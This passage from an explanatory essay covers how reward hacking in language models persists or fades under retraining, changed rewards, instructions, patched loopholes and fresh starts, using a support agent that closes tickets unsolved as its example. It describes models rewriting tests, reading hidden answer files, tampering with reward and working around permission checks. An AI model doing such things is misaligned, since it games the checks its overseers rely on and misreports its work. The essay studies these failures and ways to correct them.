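Denison and colleagues then tried to train the misconduct out of their model. After the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless, it rewrote its reward about as often as before. Retraining it to stop flattering users, the mildest form of cheating it had learned, made it tamper with its reward much less often, but still more often than a model that had never learned to cheat.

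MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model safety training based on ordinary chat prompts. It then behaved well in chat but continued to misbehave as an agent, when it used tools to carry out tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a version of GPT-4.1 that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but several prompts related to coding still led it to give many.

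In the notation used for the support agent, the later training brought π(misconduct | chat) close to zero but left π(misconduct | coding) high. A company that tests its retrained agent only in chat could easily conclude that the retraining had worked.

These results support a limited form of premise 5, that later training does not reliably undo the change. The misconduct survived mainly in situations that the later training had left out, and when MacDiarmid and colleagues made the safety training more varied, it worked. The misconduct was also a side effect of the original training rather than the behaviour it rewarded. A trick that earned reward thousands of times might be harder to remove, but developers know which trick they rewarded, so they can train against it where it occurs.

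### Taking the reward away

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, removed the reward from a model that was already hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open programming model, on problems with incomplete tests that it could pass by cheating. One hack was to return an object defined as equal to everything, so that it matched the right answer in any comparison. A second, complete set of tests measured whether the program worked, but the model received no reward for passing them.

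Beigi and colleagues counted hacks as common once they made up at least a quarter of all attempts at two checks in a row, which happened by step 164 of training. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, they made several copies of the model and continued training each one with a different reward, without telling it that anything had changed.

They also measured whether each copy still understood the hacks, by showing it a fixed set of hacked solutions and asking whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The score is the share of hacks for which the model answered all three questions well. It was 0.74 at the time of the switch.

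| Reward after the switch | Hack rate | Understanding of the hacks |
|---|---|---|
| The same incomplete tests | Rises towards 65% | 0.78 |
| The complete tests | 6% after 20 steps, later 3% | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 4–7% | Falls towards 0.15 |

Once it was rewarded for passing the complete tests, the model largely stopped hacking within 20 steps, although it had taken more than 160 to learn to hack. This is evidence against a strong version of premise 5, but not evidence that the model re-planned as Nadia did, because the change in reward affected it only through further training.

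After one copy of the model had trained for 80 steps on the complete tests, Beigi and colleagues gave it the incomplete tests again. Its hack rate rose from 3% back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They connect this to the score for understanding, which had barely changed while the hacking stopped. The model had kept the ability to hack and could resume once hacking was rewarded again.

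The copy's starting point alone explains some of that speed. It was still hacking in 3% of its attempts, so training had something to reinforce from the start. According to the two-action formula, an action that starts at 3% reaches 25% about seven times as fast as one that starts at 0.4%. If the original model hacked that rarely before training, this difference would fully account for the faster return. Either way, a company that retires a flawed metric and later adopts another with the same flaw should expect the old trick to come back quickly.

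The random reward is the closest match to a company that retires a metric and puts nothing in its place. It favoured neither hacking nor honest work, so in the bandit model it would cause drift but no steady change. Instead, the hack rate fell to between 4% and 7%, and the trained model's understanding of the hacks faded too. The random updates may have damaged its skills, including hacking, but the hacking still did not persist, contrary to what one would expect from the argument.

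The test was also easy in that 60% of the model's attempts were not hacks when the reward changed, so training had plenty of alternatives to reinforce. The bandit model predicts slow recovery only when honest work has become rare. Harder cases would be Qwen2.5-7B, which hacked in 96% of its attempts at the arithmetic puzzles, and a support agent that has sent only stock replies for months. Beigi and colleagues tested reward switches on only one model, and only on programming tasks.

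### Repeating a hack within one session

A model can also persist in a trick without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, on a simulated computer with the answer in a hidden file. They counted opening the file as a hack. Each session had ten games, and the model could remember everything from the earlier ones.

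The experiment consisted of 20 sessions with each of five models. Two never hacked. The other three, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often played several games before they found the file. Once a model had opened the file in one game, it almost always did so again in later games.

The weights stayed the same throughout. Only the session text changed, and it now included a successful hack. Roth and colleagues describe hacking as addictive, but there are more ordinary explanations. A model that has found the file can find it again more easily, and nothing in the first hack discouraged another. Language models also tend to continue the patterns in a text, so three hacks in a session make a fourth more likely.

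The file kept giving the right answer, so the reward was not retired in this case either. Roth and colleagues could turn the experiment into a devaluation test by announcing after the fifth game that a win no longer counts if the player has opened the file. A model that opened the file in order to win should then stop. If it continued, its own earlier hacks might be prompting it, just as seeing a hard ticket prompts Ruth to send the stock reply.

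Something similar could happen to a support agent that works through a whole day's queue in one session. If it sends a stock reply at nine in the morning, it may keep sending them until the evening, because a memo that arrives at noon has to outweigh dozens of its own earlier replies. Unlike Ruth, who brings her habit back to work the next morning, the agent starts afresh in the next session unless the company lets it keep notes on how it handled yesterday's tickets.

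## What ends the old behaviour in a model: instructions, closed loopholes, further training, a fresh start

On 2 March the company still has an agent that closes nine in ten hard tickets without solving them. The company could tell the agent to stop, change the software so that a stock reply no longer closes a ticket, train the agent further, or replace it. A manager can do much the same with staff by making an announcement, tightening the checks, retraining people or hiring new ones. Each remedy's effect on the agent depends on whether the agent learned narrow heuristics, pursues closed tickets for their own sake, or seeks reward.

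### Telling the agent to stop

Instructions are easy to give and take effect at once, but models do not always follow them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated heavily on a task from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and that models sometimes cheated even when METR had told them not to. A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, repeated the task. o3 had to make a training program more efficient, and it could cheat by copying a finished reference model instead of training one. It cheated in all ten runs. Instructions that explicitly ruled out copying did not help. When the participant added one line warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three of ten runs.

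The clearer instructions described what the user wanted. The warning also described the consequences of cheating, which is the kind of information a reward-seeker acts on. That explanation would fit the finding by Højmark and colleagues that later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader. But ten runs per prompt are too few to establish it, and the word "cheating" may have mattered as much as the threat.

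Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tried instructions on a wider range of work, including customer service. One agent had to end every conversation with a link where the customer could rate it, and could game the rating by leaving out the link when a customer was angry. In another setting, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. When told not to use the particular trick available to it, every model gamed less except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had gamed little to begin with. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell only slightly on programming problems with one incorrect test. A real company would seldom know every trick in advance, as the researchers point out, so its instructions would probably work less well.

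Most of those models date from 2025. Newer ones still hack against instructions, though less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of programming problems with no honest solution when given no special instructions, and 20.0% when given a prompt against hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, although monitoring caught rare cases in which it worked around broken permission checks.

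Instructions may do much less against a trick that training has recently rewarded. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that it could fool by supplying its own test function. Afterwards it hacked in 49.8% of its attempts under the prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade hacking. An instruction worked much better in another experiment, in which they fine-tuned the same model until it accepted every harmful request. A prompt telling it to refuse brought acceptance down to 26.2%, compared with zero for the original model.

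Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the way it responds without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every other prompt. A habit learned under a prompt that leaves the model close to its default should therefore spread everywhere, while a habit learned in a more unusual character should stay with that character. Across 120 fine-tuned models, they measured how far the training prompt moved a model's internal activity from its default, and how far the habit later stayed confined to that prompt. The average correlation between the two was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for a Llama model.

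If the support agent learned its trick under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", a new prompt is therefore unlikely to remove it. If it learned the trick while playing a brisk character the company invented for the help desk, dropping the character might be enough to stop it. This could work even if the trick is a narrow heuristic, because the old prompt may be part of what triggers it.

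### An agent with the memo in its prompt

Suppose the prompt at the start of each of the agent's sessions now includes the company's memo saying that closing times no longer count. The memo gives only a reward-seeking agent a reason to drop the stock reply, and that agent then has to guess what does count.

A better memo would include an instruction, such as "Do not close a ticket until the fault is fixed." Developers train most language models to follow instructions, so the instruction sets one trained tendency against another. Which is stronger may depend on how long the company rewarded the trick. Suppose the instruction divides the odds of a stock reply by 100. An agent that sends the reply 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 0.09 to 1, or about 8%. An agent that sends it 99.9% of the time has odds of 999 to 1, which fall to about 10 to 1, or 91%. Before the memo, a manager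 would barely have noticed a difference between these agents.

Real instructions don't necessarily change all odds by the same factor. Depth of training can't be the whole explanation either, because Zhao and colleagues' model hacked only about half the time and the ban still made no difference.

The instruction also has to be in the prompt every time. If somebody deletes the line while tidying up the prompt in June, the agent goes back to closing 90% of hard tickets unsolved. An employee who read the memo in March should still know in June what it said. But Owen missed the memo because he was on leave, whereas the agent gets the instruction whenever it is in the prompt. The company can find out how much it depends on the line by removing it for a small sample of tickets and having someone check the results.

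### Closing the loophole

If the support desk's software kept each ticket open until the customer confirmed the fix, the agent could no longer close tickets by sending the stock reply, much as central marking stopped New York's teachers from inflating scores. But without further training, the agent's policy would not change, and it could still use any other way of closing tickets early.

If they do continue training, the stock reply earns nothing and becomes less likely. Training also strengthens whatever earns the most under the new rules, which may be another trick. To study this, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, repeatedly patched a model's exploits while it trained. They built simulations of real and invented regulations, in which the model proposes a strategy in words and earns a score for the outcome. In one, a traveller tries to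 reach a destination as cheaply as possible. The model suggested booking a cheaper flight that continues past the real destination and skipping the last leg. It also recommended taking only hand luggage, since the airline sends checked bags to the ticket's final destination.

Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system wrote a rule against it and added the rule to the model's prompt. From then on, strategies that broke the rule earned nothing. Liu and colleagues ran five of the simulations for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Its later, lower-scoring strategies often relied on an old exploit reworded to comply with the new rules, as in the simulations of drug patents and credit cards. Many of the new rules banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism available.

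A company that bans stock replies could likewise end up with an agent that writes two original sentences and closes the ticket.

The reward in these simulations gave extra credit to any permitted strategy that beat the best score so far, so the model could always gain from finding a new loophole or disguising an old one. Its success at finding loopholes depended on training as well as on the growing list of rules. On regulations with known historical loopholes, the trained model found 61% of them, compared with 43% for a model that was given its own list of patches but never had its weights updated. Making penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. A second language model determined what each strategy would earn, so Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of how the process works, not of how much damage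 it would do in real markets.

Patches may last longer if they state their purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic on a customer-service test in which the policy ruled out a direct modification and the model reached the same result indirectly. When the policy explained that the intent was to prevent any path to the modification, the model stopped using the workaround. On the support desk, the rule "No ticket should close while the customer still has the fault" covers stock replies, false duplicates and tricks nobody has thought of yet. Stating the purpose should help most with an agent that follows instructions but exploits gaps in them. It offers little protection against a heuristic that operates regardless of the rule's purpose.

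After its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misconduct and was also expanding its alignment training.

### Training the agent further

Retraining can work quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning it again on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous case. A similarly small amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%.

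Wang and colleagues trace much of the misconduct to a few features inside the model, patterns of activity that also appear when it processes quotations from morally questionable or sarcastic characters. Strengthening one of these features made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misconduct. If one feature causes many kinds of misconduct, a little good data on almost any subject may be enough to weaken it. An agent with separate heuristics for intermittent faults, long log files and impatient customers may have no such shared feature, so the company might need examples of each kind of ticket.

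Recovery was incomplete even for GPT-4o. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The version retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the version retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on another subject mainly stops the misconduct from spreading, while training on the same subject does more to undo what the model first learned to do wrong. The support agent would therefore need training on good answers to hard tickets, because good answers about billing might improve its general conduct without removing the stock reply.

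A fall in gaming during training can also be temporary. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the tests. In about the first ten steps, the models often replaced the tests but still failed, because their programs couldn't pass the tests they had written. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. Many problems were too hard for them, so honest attempts earned little reward, and around step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests. This time they replaced the checks with commands that only printed a message and could not fail. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its attempts and Llama 3.2 3B in 78.9%.

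A developer who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the models had stopped hacking. Whether they returned to it depended on how often honest work earned a reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, but Llama still returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, both models went back to hacking sooner. The support desk could have the same problem if it rewards only fixes that customers confirm and few customers reply. Tracing a fault would then rarely earn a reward, and training would favour any remaining loophole.

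Wu and Tang also tried to discourage hacking while leaving the loophole open. They recorded the models' internal activity on pairs of sentences, one about taking a shortcut, such as closing tickets without fixing anything, and the other about doing the job properly. During training, they reduced the reward for attempts with activity similar to that for the shortcut sentences. In the better version of this method, the final hacking rate was 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama, a large improvement that still left plenty of hacking.

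Because the loophole stayed open, this experiment does not show what happens when a developer corrects a flawed reward and continues training. Beigi and colleagues' model soon stopped most of its hacking after such a correction, but it still made many other attempts that training could reinforce. A much harder experiment would lock the tests and continue training Wu and Tang's hacking version of Phi-4-mini. With the tests locked, that version solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without the loophole. Training would have very few honest solutions to reinforce, so the two-action formula suggests that recovery could take a long time.

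It may be easier to stop a habit from forming. Zhao and colleagues repeated their training on the flawed grader with an added penalty for changing the model's default behaviour:

training loss = ordinary loss + 0.05 × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL here measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are when they respond without a system prompt. With the penalty, the model hacked in at most 0.2% of its attempts under every prompt tested, including the one used in training. It solved 44.2% of the problems under its training prompt, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before any training. Penalizing changes under the training prompt also stopped the hacking, but the model then improved much less at programming.

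The method needs an original model that behaves well. If the company applied it to the agent as it stands on 2 March, the penalty would preserve the stock reply along with the agent's other behaviour.

### Starting again

When an employee leaves, their habits leave too, though a colleague may have picked them up. The company can discard the agent's weights just as completely, but it has to decide how far back to go, and it loses more useful training the further back it goes. It could return to the checkpoint from January or to the general-purpose model it started with, or it could pay to train a new model from random weights.

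Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after training that rewarded successful reasoning. The later versions gamed between 32% and 170% more often, which suggests the company might reduce gaming by going back to an earlier version. But the earlier versions also made less progress on some of the more complicated tasks, and a model that can't get far in a task has little chance to game it. Part of the improvement from going back would therefore come from having a less capable agent.

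Wu and Tang's experiment makes a stronger case for a fresh start. They also trained copies of their two models with the tests locked. When the researchers later unlocked the tests, these copies hacked in only 2.5% and 1.9% of their attempts, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% for the other copies, which had the same opportunity. Closing the loophole before training left the models with little tendency to exploit it, whereas closing it afterwards would prevent the hacking but leave a model that had already learned to try.

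Zhao and colleagues found another possible drawback of continuing from an old checkpoint. They trained models on one habit without a system prompt, then on a second habit under a specific prompt. The first stage made the second habit spread more to other prompts, even when the two habits were unrelated. When a model had first learned to mention goblins, for instance, the gap in flattery between the second-stage prompt and other prompts fell from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. When both stages taught reward hacking, the gap fell from 51.0 to 5.8 points. A checkpoint that has learned one hack may therefore be more likely to carry the next one into unrelated work.

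The general-purpose model already has tendencies of its own, so going back to it is not a completely fresh start. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, before any reward could have taught them to. New employees also bring habits from their previous jobs. A model trained from random weights would inherit nothing from the old weights, but it would still learn from whatever is in the new training data.

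### A successor trained on old tickets

Suppose the company goes back to the general-purpose model and, to save time, fine-tunes it on the old agent's records. This is like having a new employee spend a week copying an experienced one. Of the old agent's last 100,000 tickets, 10,000 were hard. It sent a stock reply to 9,000 of these and traced the fault in the other 1,000, which took about three days each. Suppose also that one customer in ten gives up after a stock reply and never writes again.

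Fine-tuning on examples pushes a model towards the proportions it finds in them, so the successor's policy depends on which tickets the company keeps.

| Tickets the company keeps | Hard tickets with a real fix | Hard tickets with a stock reply | Share of stock replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Those closed within a day | 0 | 9,000 | 100% |
| Those whose customers did not write again | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
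| Those in which an engineer verified the fix | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Keeping only the tickets closed within a day as training data would apply the retired metric again, and the successor would start out worse than the agent it replaces. The problem would also be easy to miss, because the 90,000 ordinary tickets would make up most of the data and stock replies to hard tickets only 9%. Someone who read 20 tickets at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing none of those stock replies.

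A share of 9% might not make the successor misbehave more generally. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code, although one internal feature they monitored became more active at 5%. But the successor can learn the stock reply even if its share of the whole data set is low, because every hard ticket in the data gets that reply. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, a far smaller share of hacks was enough to prepare some models to learn hacking later.

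Of the 10,000 hard tickets, an engineer would need to check only the 1,900 whose customers did not write again, because those include all the real fixes. The company could then use the 1,000 good examples and discard the rest.

Copying may also change why the agent behaves as it does. Suppose the old agent was a reward-seeker that sent stock replies because it knew the grader checked closing times. The records contain the replies but not that reason, so the successor may learn only to send a stock reply when a ticket looks hard. A memo about the grader could have stopped the old agent but have no effect on the new one. Similarly, Nadia would stop when the bonus ended, but a trainee who sat beside her while it lasted might keep sending the stock reply because that is how the desk handles hard tickets.

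A trainee can ask Nadia why she does it, and in March she can tell the trainee that the reason no longer applies. If the company has kept the old agent's reasoning, it could provide something similar for the successor by adding that reasoning to the records. That might let the successor respond to news about the grader, but it could also teach the successor to seek reward.

### Many copies of one policy

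A company that uses an AI agent for support will probably run many copies at once. Fifty copies with the same weights and prompt have the same policy. If retraining reduces unsolved closures to 10% of hard tickets, each copy will close about one hard ticket in ten unsolved. Among 50 employees, the same 10% could come from five people who close every hard ticket unsolved and 45 who never do.

The manager has to check each employee's work to find those five, and can then retrain or reassign them. With the agent, a sample of tickets from any copy gives information about all of them, and a successful correction reaches every copy on the day the company installs it. A memo that half the staff ignore still halves the gaming, if everyone had been gaming equally, but a badly worded prompt may fail on every copy of the agent.

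Copies behave differently if they run with different prompts or if their sessions contain different earlier tickets, so the company can test a new instruction on five copies before it changes the other 45. But as long as all the copies share their weights, none has the independent experience of a colleague who never took up the stock reply. If the old agent has almost stopped tracing faults, the fleet may produce hardly any examples of good work for the next round of training. The company would then have to get them from the January checkpoint, if it kept it, or from its staff.
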